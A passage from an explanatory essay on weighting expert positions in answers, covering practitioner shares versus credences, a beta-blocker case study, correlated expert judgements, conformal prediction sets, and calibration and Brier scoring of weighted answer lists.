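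A vote also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected forecasts about AI from 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variance in the forecasts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

When the weight is a share, as in the Greek thyroid survey, a reader can infer how common the position was in one group, but not whether it is correct.

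### A standard treatment that trials overturned

The history of beta-blockers, a common type of heart drug, shows how much the three weights can differ. These drugs slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Doctors have relied on them after heart attacks for several decades, according to *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The ejection fraction in that title is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and doctors call it preserved if it is 50% or more.

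Most heart attack patients with a preserved ejection fraction seem to have received beta-blockers. *Exploring the Impact of Beta-Blockers Post-Acute Myocardial Infarction* pooled 16 studies of such patients, in which 57,901 (74%) took beta-blockers and 20,654 did not. The 74% is a share of patients, not of doctors, and the studies may not be typical of ordinary care, but it fits the guidelines, most of which recommended routine use.

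The evidence for giving these patients beta-blockers was weaker than the habit of prescribing them suggested. Chinnatambi, Sakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, explain that it came largely from older trials of patients with weakened hearts, done before modern methods of reopening blocked arteries. In the 16 pooled studies, the odds of death were 27% lower among people who took the drug. But 13 were cohort studies, in which researchers follow patients without assigning the treatment, so the people who received beta-blockers may have been healthier to begin with. Under GRADE, evidence from cohort studies starts at low certainty.

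Randomised trials then tested the practice. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (Jernberg, 2026) describes REDUCE-AMI, a trial presented in 2024 that found beta-blockers did not reduce the risk of death or another heart attack in patients with a preserved ejection fraction. REBOOT, a trial that also included patients with slightly weaker hearts, followed 8,438 people. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* reports that beta-blockers were not associated with a lower risk in the first year or afterwards. American guidelines published in 2025 acknowledged REDUCE-AMI but left their recommendation unchanged.

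The reversal doesn't apply to all patients. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* describes a combined Norwegian and Danish trial in which 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers died or had a serious complication, compared with 16.3% of those not on them. It also describes a pooled analysis of 1,885 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%, in which beta-blockers reduced deaths, heart attacks and heart failure. Zhao and colleagues found no benefit in the pooled data for patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or more.

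Before the trials, the position that everyone with a preserved ejection fraction should take the drug would have had a high practitioner share and a low evidence grade. A careful reader might have given it a middling credence. After the trials, that credence should have fallen sharply, and the evidence that the drug does little for these patients deserved a better grade than the old evidence in its favour. The practitioner share probably changed much more slowly, since the guidelines had not changed. Using the share as a credence would therefore have been most misleading just after the best evidence arrived.

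### From a share to a credence

A share is easy to mistake for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, changed the wording of a report in 2025 after a reader objected that it had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. Turning a share into a legitimate credence requires a calculation, and the result depends heavily on how the experts reached their views.

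Suppose that 80 of 100 experts favour position A and 20 favour position B, and that exactly one position is correct. Each expert is right 60% of the time, and the reader starts with no preference. An expert is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely to choose A if A is correct as if B is. If the experts judge independently, each vote for A multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each vote for B divides them by 1.5:

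Odds for A = 1.5^80 / 1.5^20 = 1.5^60

That is about 37 billion to 1. Agreement among 80 fairly unreliable people shouldn't make anyone that sure of anything. The calculation goes wrong by assuming that the experts are independent, which means that once we know which position is correct, learning that one expert got it wrong doesn't change the chance that another did too.

Now suppose the 100 experts trained at five schools, 20 at each, and all adopted their school's view. The 80 to 20 split is then four schools against one. The odds are 1.5^3, or 3.375 to 1, and the credence in A is 3.375/4.375, or about 77%.

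Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Each expert in the five schools shares every error with 19 of the other 99 experts and has errors unrelated to those of the rest, so r is 19/99, or about 0.19. The effective number is 100/(1 + 19), or 5. If r stayed at 0.19, the effective number for even a million experts would be only slightly more than five.

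Researchers have applied the formula to language models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

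More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A designer who polled several models and presented the split in their votes as a credence would probably overstate the case for the winning position.

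Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. The pattern of dependence matters as well as the amount. In the table below, every row has 100 experts who split 80 to 20, and every independent judgement is right 60% of the time.

| How the experts formed their views | Independent judgements, A to B | Odds for A | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
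| All 100 judged independently | 80 to 20 | 37 billion to 1 | almost 1 |
| 44 of A's supporters share one judgement, and the other 56 experts judged independently | 37 to 20 | 985 to 1 | 0.999 |
| Five schools of 20 each took a single view | 4 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 0.77 |
| All 80 of A's supporters share one judgement, and the 20 dissenters judged independently | 1 to 20 | 1 to 2,217 | 0.0005 |

The formula gives an effective number of about five for both the group with a bloc of 44 and the five schools, yet the credence is 0.999 for the first and 0.77 for the second. In the last row, the minority is almost certainly right.

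The reader's initial odds and the experts' reliability matter too. In the five-school case, a reader who began with odds of 4 to 1 against A would end with 46% credence in A. If the schools were right 75% of the time instead of 60%, a reader with no initial preference would end with 96%. For many disputes nobody has measured either reliability or dependence, so the accuracy of a credence derived from a survey depends on guesses about both.

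### When another expert adds evidence

Philosophers have debated how much weight a layperson should give to the number of experts on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same views, but their agreement adds no evidence, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

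Goldman turned this into a test. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and that expert Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds for the claim by

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right but only 60% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is about 1.33, and the agreement is some evidence for X's view. Y doesn't need to be fully independent of X, only somewhat better than chance at noticing X's mistakes. Y might do this by running a separate experiment, or by hearing X's reasons and looking for flaws in them.

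Goldman accepts that a layperson may be right to side with the majority when almost all the experts agree and are somewhat independent of one another. When experts are more evenly split, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

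A shared bias can make experts dependent even if none of them copies another. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Doctors who had read mainly the company-sponsored reports could all be too optimistic about the drugs without speaking to each other.

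Other philosophers think this argument discounts followers too heavily. *When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. It also offers a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts on each side. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that followers often choose whom to follow with care. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates the objection with Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying suggests that she passed that check, which gives an onlooker some extra reason to trust her.

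Barnett replies that the extra evidence comes from Chad's check of Beth's reliability. If we already knew that Chad had judged Beth reliable, learning that he then copied her answer would add nothing. In Barnett's account, Chad's opinion is completely dependent on Beth's if someone who knew her answer could have predicted his with certainty. This seems the better account of what followers add, and it is compatible with Lackey's point, because we often don't know in advance whether an expert will endorse a colleague's view.

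Barnett's account also covers people who have never met. Suppose there are two rules for telling male chickens from female ones, each right 90% of the time. Millions of people use a rule based on how the bird struts, and one woman uses a rule based on its head movements. If nobody ever misapplies a rule, and the millions say "male" while she says "female", an onlooker should consider male and female equally likely. Specialists who all follow the same guideline can be like the millions who share one rule.

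Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective, and argues that a group of experts benefits from both. To protect the first kind, the IPCC guidance suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

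### Answers that are more popular than expected

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person in a survey to vote and to predict how everyone else will vote. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no but expected to be in the minority. The "yes" vote was therefore smaller than predicted, which made the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

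Weighting votes by confidence can't reliably identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions. On both, two thirds of people vote "yes" with 67% confidence, and the rest vote "no" with 83% confidence. On the first question, everyone knows that "yes" would get 95% of the vote if it were correct and 67% if it were wrong. On the second, everyone knows it would get 67% if correct and 17% if wrong. The correct answer is therefore "no" on the first question and "yes" on the second, although the votes and the confidence are identical.

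The predictions reveal the difference between the two questions. Given the example's probabilities, voters would predict an average "yes" vote of 81% on the first question and 42% on the second. The actual "yes" vote of 67% is below the prediction on the first question and above it on the second.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including 80 pictures of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

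The surprisingly popular method picks a winner without giving it a probability, which limits its use in a weighted answer. It also needs experts to predict how others will answer, and most surveys of experts never collect those predictions. The method can't supply evidence that nobody has, either. Before the beta-blocker trials, it could at best have picked the view among cardiologists that fitted the older evidence.

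### Weights in words

Many answers express weights in words such as "likely" or "doubtful", and readers don't always interpret these words as the writer intended. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. People tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable.

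In a pluralistic answer, this tendency would make strong and weak positions look more alike, which is a mild form of false balance. Budescu and colleagues found that printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

Even a reader who knows the official ranges may learn little from a term like "likely", which covers everything from 66% to 100% and so could describe either a modest lead or a near certainty. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that their knowledge of the guidance also varied, with physical scientists knowing it better than authors from other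 fields.

Words also make it easy to confuse one kind of weight with another. "Low confidence that the drug prevents strokes" can mean there is little evidence, but many readers could take it to mean the drug probably doesn't work. "About a 60% chance that it prevents strokes, based on one small trial" is harder to misread.

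## What can a reader decide from each format?

A reader who has to act must use the listed positions to make a choice. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses decision theory to compare how well probabilities and unweighted sets support that choice.

In their account, a decision problem starts with states, the ways things might be, only one of which is true. The reader chooses among actions, and a loss function gives a number for how bad each action would be in each state. If the reader also has a probability for every state, the standard rule is to choose the action with the least expected loss:

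Expected loss of an action = sum over all states of (probability of the state × loss from the action in that state)

Suppose a patient has condition A, B or C. The doctor can treat for A at once, or first order a test that always identifies the condition.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Loss from treating for A | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Loss from testing first | 2 | 2 | 2 |

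Treating for A has an expected loss of 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 2, or 1.6. Testing always has a loss of 2, so the doctor should treat. Some patients will have B and do badly, but Hullman and colleagues argue that a bad outcome doesn't make a decision wrong if it was the best one given the information at the time.

Now suppose that B is more dangerous, and treating a B patient for A causes a loss of 20. The expected loss from treatment rises to 3.1, so the doctor should test, even though the probabilities haven't changed and A is still much more likely. A doctor who saw only a ranking with A on top might treat in both situations, which would be a mistake in this one.

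The ranking isn't enough to make the choice, even when the loss from missing B is 10. If ties are allowed, the order A, B, C fits both a case where A is certain and one where A and B are equally likely and C is impossible. Treatment has an expected loss of 0 in the first case and 5 in the second.

### Why calibrated weights are enough

If the weights are calibrated and the doctor has no other relevant information, she can act as if they were the true probabilities. Among 1,000 patients with the weights above, about 800 will have A, 150 will have B and 50 will have C. With the original losses, the total loss is 1,600 if she treats them all for A and 2,000 if she tests them all. She can't tell which 150 patients have B, so no other policy based on the weights alone does better than treating everyone for A. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly argues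 that probabilities are useful for decisions when a finite set of them is calibrated.

Readers who rate the harm of each error differently can also use the same weights. A doctor who rates the harm of missing B at 20 can work out from them that she should test, without asking for a new answer.

Calibrated weights can still be useless for making a decision. Hullman and colleagues measure the value of information by how much it lowers the expected loss of someone who uses it perfectly. In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have the weights above and half have weights of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. A doctor who knows only the overall rates of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 should test everyone, for an average loss of 2. With individual weights, she would treat the first half and test the rest, lowering the average loss to 1.8. A model that gave every patient the overall rates would be perfectly calibrated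 but would not reduce her loss, and neither would a flat list naming A, B and C for every patient.

Full calibration is also hard to achieve when there are many possible answers, because the data needed grows exponentially with their number. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker property, decision calibration, is enough for a cautious reader to take the weights at face value. Roughly, the weights have to be right on average among the cases where they lead to the same action. If the weights lead a doctor to treat 500 patients for A, and the average weight for B among those patients is 0.10, about 50 of them should have B. If the weights come with no guarantee of any kind, the most cautious policy is to ignore them and prepare for the worst possible state, so for a reader that cautious, a weighted answer from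 an unchecked model is no better than a flat list.

### Strategies for an unweighted list

Suppose the doctor receives only the names A, B and C. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways she might use them, and whether she treats or tests depends on which way she chooses.

She might check her own guess against the list, as some participants in an image-labelling study described doing. Hullman and colleagues model such a reader as rescaling her probabilities for the listed conditions so that they keep their relative sizes but add up to the rate at which such lists contain the truth. In their example, she starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for A, B and C. After seeing a list with a 95% success rate that names only B and C, she moves to 0.05 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.32 for C. The method is plausible but unsound, because it assumes that the possible lists never overlap. If the list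 names all three conditions, her probabilities don't change.

A doctor who dislikes uncertainty might treat every listed condition as equally likely and all others as impossible. A cautious doctor might choose the action whose worst result is least bad.

| How the doctor uses the answer | Loss from treating for A | Loss from testing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true weights | 1.6 | 2 | Treat |
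| Keeps a guess of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.6 | 2 | Treat |
| Keeps a guess of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 | 3.7 | 2 | Test |
| Treats A, B and C as equally likely | 4 | 2 | Test |
| Guards against the worst condition | 10 | 2 | Test |

The last row shows worst-case losses, and the others show expected losses. Hullman and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify a single best procedure for a reader who receives only a set and wants to minimize expected loss. The two cautious readings at the bottom of the table result in an extra loss of 0.4 per patient here. If the loss from missing B were 20, they would lead to the right choice, but only by luck, since neither takes account of how likely B is.

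A doctor who had seen hundreds of unranked lists naming A, B and C, and remembered that 80% of those patients turned out to have A, could work out the missing weights from experience. Most people who ask a language model a question don't have that kind of record.

Lists can also help in ways this arithmetic leaves out. When there are a thousand possible diagnoses, a short list saves the doctor from considering them all, and she can spend the time examining the patient for signs of the few listed.

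### How to build a prediction set

Some unweighted lists carry more information than a plain list. A prediction set, for example, has a stated rate at which sets like it contain the true answer. The usual method, split conformal prediction, can turn any model's probabilities into such sets. Suppose a designer wants a rate of 90% and has 99 past cases with known diagnoses, none used to train the model.

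1. For each past case, the designer takes the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability.
2. The designer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. With n past cases and an error rate of α, the position of the cutoff is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, the set includes every condition whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

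If the cutoff is 0.88, the set includes every condition with a probability of at least 0.12. The set for the patient in the example would include A and B but not C, which has a probability of only 0.05.

The method works because, when all 100 scores are sorted, a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have a true score in any place, so the chance that it falls in the lowest 90 is 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though a poor model will tend to produce long sets.

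The rate at which sets contain the truth is an average over patients. If sets contain the truth for 855 of 900 routine patients and 45 of 100 unusual ones, the overall rate is 90%, but an unusual patient's set is more likely to miss the truth than contain it. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes misread the rate as a guarantee for each patient.

The designer also needs past cases with known answers to set how often a prediction set includes the correct answer. The thyroid dispute has no such cases, so a flat list of its three treatments has no such rate. Results about prediction sets therefore don't automatically apply to flat lists of expert positions.

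### When a set is as good as the full weights

A set can completely replace the weights for one kind of reader. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who wants a promise that "my loss will be no more than this, in at least 95% of cases", with the promised limit as low as possible on average. In finance, this limit is called the value at risk.

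They prove that if this reader has only a set that contains the truth at the chosen rate, her best strategy is to pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. They also prove that if the designer has chosen the sets well, this strategy gives her guarantees as good as any she could get from the full probabilities.

The best possible policy recommends an action for each patient and promises a limit on the loss. For each patient, the states in which the action stays within that limit form a set. The limit holds in 95% of cases, so these sets contain the true state 95% of the time. A reader who guards against the worst state in each set can therefore do at least as well as the original policy. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) independently reached a similar result for statistical studies. It shows that a worst-case choice over some confidence set can match or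 beat any recommendation that comes with a limit on loss at a chosen confidence level.

But the best set depends on the reader's losses, and it can look strange. Suppose missing B again means a loss of 10, testing now means a loss of 3, and the doctor wants a limit on her loss that holds with probability 0.85 for this patient. Treating for A leads to a loss of at most 2 if the patient has A or C, which together have a probability of 0.85. That is less than the loss of 3 she could guarantee by testing, so the best set for her is A and C. This set leaves out B, which is three times as likely as C and much more harmful to miss, so anyone who read it as a list of plausible diagnoses would be badly misled.

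Value at risk has a weakness as a goal, because it ignores how bad the remaining 15% of cases are. If the loss from missing B were 1,000 instead of 10, the set would still be A and C, and the doctor would still treat. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes. With the original loss of 10, the average over the worst 15% is 10 for treating and 3 for testing, so the doctor should test.

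Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out what a reader should do if she has only a set and its error rate but cares about expected loss. Her expected loss from an action could be as high as

L_in + α × (L_out − L_in)

Here L_in is the worst loss inside the set, L_out is the worst loss outside it, and α is the error rate. If L_out is smaller than L_in, the second term is zero. For the set of A and C, the expected loss from treating could be as high as 2 + 0.15 × (10 − 2), or 3.2. Testing has a loss of 3, so the doctor should test. The error rate is the residual weight of the set, and adding it can make an unweighted list much safer to use. The reader still has to think about what the list might have left out.

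The guarantee also holds only on average over all the doctor's decisions. Suppose a policy assigns 900 patients to drug treatment and 100 to surgery, and the guarantee fails in 5% of the 1,000 cases. All 50 failures could be among the 100 surgical patients. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* and build sets whose guarantee holds separately for each action. These sets may lead to more cautious choices than the best policy would.

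Kiyani and colleagues tested their own method on chest X-rays from people who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. A neural network estimated the probability of each diagnosis, and the possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or test further. Choosing the action with the highest expected benefit under calibrated probabilities gave the best average result, but it meant doing nothing for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. Choosing the action with the least bad worst case across a specially designed set of possible diagnoses reduced that figure to below 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%.

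Part of this contrast comes from the scores that Kiyani and colleagues gave to each outcome. Doing nothing scored 10 for a healthy person and 0 for someone with COVID-19, while further testing scored 4 and 8. If a patient has a 60% chance of being healthy and a 40% chance of having COVID-19, doing nothing has an expected score of 6 and testing has 5.6, so the expected-benefit rule favors doing nothing, which few doctors would accept. If the scores had made a missed case of COVID-19 much worse, that rule would have led to more cautious choices too. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two rules serve different goals than that sets are a better format. The sets also came from the network's probabilities, so the designer needed weights even though the reader didn't.

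### When the reader has extra information

A calibrated weight can mislead a specialist who has evidence the model didn't use. Suppose a model works only from blood tests and gives diagnoses A, B and C weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The specialist can also see whether the patient has a rash, which occurs in 80% of patients with B and 10% of patients with A or C.

Among 1,000 patients with these weights, 205 will have the rash: 80 with A, 120 with B and 5 with C. The chance of B in patients with the rash is therefore 59%. If missing B has a loss of 10 and testing has a loss of 2, treating one of these patients for A has an expected loss of 5.9. The specialist should test the 205 patients with the rash and treat the other 795 for A. Her total loss would be about 800, half the 1,600 from treating everyone for A based on the weights alone. The model is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 patients,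 but its weights are badly wrong for those with a rash.

She can account for the rash by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio, as a doctor does after an X-ray. But she has to know that the model hasn't already used it. If the model worked from her notes and they included the rash, she would count the rash twice.

Sometimes the specialist can't find the best policy just by trusting higher weights more. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a decision maker rational if, whenever she would treat at one level of confidence, she would also treat if her own confidence or the model's were higher. They prove that such a person can be unable to make the best decisions even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The table below shows how this can happen, using invented data for 200 patients who might benefit from a treatment.

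| Doctor's own view | Model's weight for benefit: 0.4 | Model's weight for benefit: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 5 of 50 benefit | 40 of 50 benefit |
| Hopeful | 35 of 50 benefit | 20 of 50 benefit |

The model is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients with a weight of 0.4 benefit, as do 60 of the 100 with a weight of 0.6. The doctor's view is informative too, since 55 of her hopeful cases benefit and only 45 of her doubtful ones. But among the patients she is hopeful about, those with the higher weight are less likely to benefit. This could happen if a blood marker that usually predicts benefit predicts the opposite in those patients.

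If wrongly treating and wrongly withholding treatment are equally bad, the best policy gets 150 of the 200 decisions right. That policy withholds treatment when the doctor and the model are both at their most confident. A doctor who is rational in this sense would never do that if she also treated less promising cases. She can get at most 140 decisions right, by treating every patient except when she is doubtful and the model's weight is 0.4.

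Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem does not arise if the chance of benefit never falls as the doctor's or the model's confidence rises. Calibrating the model separately for each level of the doctor's confidence is one way to meet this condition. For the cases in the table, the model would then give weights of 0.1 and 0.8 to the doubtful ones and 0.7 and 0.4 to the hopeful ones, and the doctor could treat whenever the weight was above 0.5.

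A model that meets this condition is also easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that a doctor needs to learn only one cutoff for the model's weight at each level of her own confidence. With five confidence levels and 101 possible weights, she would learn five cutoffs. Without the condition, she might have to learn the right action for each of the 505 combinations.

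The same idea can work with sets of answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the expert proposes a list, and the model then removes and adds entries. The designer limits how often the model may drop a true answer that the expert listed and, separately, how often it may fail to add one that she missed. The model therefore uses two probability cutoffs. For example, it might keep a condition from the expert's list if its probability is at least 0.05, but add a new one only at 0.20 or higher. Choosing the cutoffs requires past cases with both the expert's list and the true answer.

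## How can the weights be checked?

Calibrated weights help a reader choose well, but nobody can tell by looking at a list whether its weights are calibrated. Someone has to compare them with a record of what turned out to be true. For a list of several answers, *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the methods, describes three versions of that comparison:

- Confidence calibration looks only at the top answer. Among lists whose top weight is 0.6, the top answer should be right 60% of the time.
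- Classwise calibration looks at each answer separately. Among patients whose weight for pneumonia is 0.3, about 30% should have it, wherever it ranks on their lists.
- Multiclass calibration looks at the whole list. Among patients with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same three conditions, each condition should occur at its stated rate.

Say a model gives 1,000 patients those weights for A, B and C, and 600 of them have A, 100 have B and 300 have C. The model has confidence calibration because its weight for A is right, but its weights for B and C are swapped, which is a serious mistake if C is the dangerous condition. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that researchers usually test only confidence calibration, and warns that the fuller kind could matter when an unlikely outcome would be very harmful.

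Classwise calibration can hide errors too. Suppose answer A has a weight of 0.4 in 200 cases. It leads the list in 100 of them, and another answer leads with 0.6 in the other 100. If A is right in 30 of the first group and 50 of the second, it is right in 40% of all cases, which matches its weight, but the weight is too high when A leads. Only a test of multiclass calibration is sure to catch such errors, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that this test takes impractically many cases when lists are long.

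### The Brier score

Calibration doesn't reward a forecaster for knowing anything about the individual case. The Brier score does, and it covers the whole list:

Brier score = sum over all answers of (weight − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. A perfect list scores 0, and a list that puts all its weight on one wrong answer scores 2. In this example, the true chances of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

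| Weights stated for A, B and C | Score if A is right | If B is right | If C is right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.017 | 1.657 | 1.777 | 0.685 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |

Lower scores are better, so the overconfident weights in the third row do worse than equal weights, even though they rank the three answers correctly. A flat list states no weights, but a reader who assumed its entries were equally likely would get the score in the second row. Overconfident weights have to be heavily exaggerated to score worse than equal weights. Weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 are also overconfident, but their average score of 0.575 is still better than that of equal weights.

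The average score has two parts:

Average score = (1 − sum of p²) + sum of (w − p)²

Here p is the true chance of each answer and w is its stated weight. The first part is 0.54 in the example, and no forecaster can reduce it without learning more about the case. The second part is zero only when every weight equals the true chance. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe.

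The score also distinguishes informative weights from ones that are calibrated but uninformative. In the hypothetical clinic with two kinds of patient, the forecaster who gave everyone the overall rates would average 0.545, while one who gave each patient the right individual chances would average 0.365.

Brier scores from different studies are often not comparable because the studies calculate them differently. Puri and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors by the number of answers on the list. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models on four-choice questions, scores only the probability of the chosen answer, so a model that guesses at random and assigns 25% to each guess averages 0.1875.

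### Answers that are not on the list

The three weights in the example could sum to 1 because A, B and C were the only possibilities. Most lists of expert positions are incomplete, so their weights should sum to less than 1, with the remainder left for positions not listed.

If the true chances are 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.50 for something else, a list that gives all four chances has an average score of 0.635. If the list instead gives only the three named answers, scaled up to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 so that they sum to 1, its average score is 1.00. This second list has the named answers in the right order and proportions, but each weight is twice the true chance.

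An evaluator can easily miss this error by scoring only the cases where the right answer was on the list. In those cases, A, B and C occur at rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the inflated weights get an average score of 0.54. The accurate weights for the three named answers get 0.655, which makes the better forecaster look worse. Evaluators can fix this by keeping every case and adding a "none of these" entry, which counts as right whenever the true answer is missing from the list. *ConfidenceBench* similarly keeps the questions a model refuses to answer, replacing each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because dropping them would raise the score of any model that refuses the hardest questions.

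Puri and colleagues found that training may not teach a model to leave some weight unassigned when all its answers could be wrong. They trained a small model to list three answers with a confidence for each, and rewarded it for good Brier scores. In one test, they removed some of the passages needed to answer trivia questions, so the model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time. The confidences should have summed to well under 1 on most questions, but they still summed to 1. The confidence in the top answer missed the actual success rate by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 13 for a model trained to give a single answer.

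When more than one answer can be right, the sum of the weights no longer shows how much weight is left. In that case, Puri and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one answer is right as 1 minus the product of the chances that each is wrong. For two answers at 0.5 each, this gives 0.75. The formula assumes the answers are right or wrong independently. If the two were always wrong together, the true figure would be 0.5.

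### Scoring practitioner shares

A credence can get a Brier score only after someone learns which answer was right. A practitioner share is a claim about what a group of experts think, so surveying that group is enough to check it.

An AI answer might tell the thyroid patient that 50% of Greek endocrinologists would remove the whole gland, 25% would remove half, 20% would choose surveillance and 5% would choose ablation. The survey found 46.8%, 20.9%, 31.3% and 1.0%. Half the sum of the four gaps, 11.3 percentage points, is the share of the total weight that the answer misplaced. If the 201 respondents were a random sample, the survey's figure for surveillance has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the answer's figure is clearly too low. Its errors on the two operations could be due to sampling error in the survey.

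A small panel of experts can provide only a rough check on the weights. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared models' repeated decisions on clinical cases with those of 25 physicians. The median case divided the physicians about as much as an 18 to 7 split would, while most of the models nearly always made the same decision each time they saw a case. A panel of that size is enough to show that a model that never varies doesn't reflect the physicians' disagreement. But an 18 to 7 split has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it couldn't show whether a stated share of 65% was more accurate than one of 80%.

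A tester with many cases needs very few experts per case. If a model states shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the tester can ask one randomly chosen expert and treat the reply as the right answer. The Brier score is calculated as before, so the true shares still get the best average score. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tried the same idea when adjusting the probabilities of image and text classifiers. One person's label per example worked as well as the full distribution of labels.

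### Testing evidence grades

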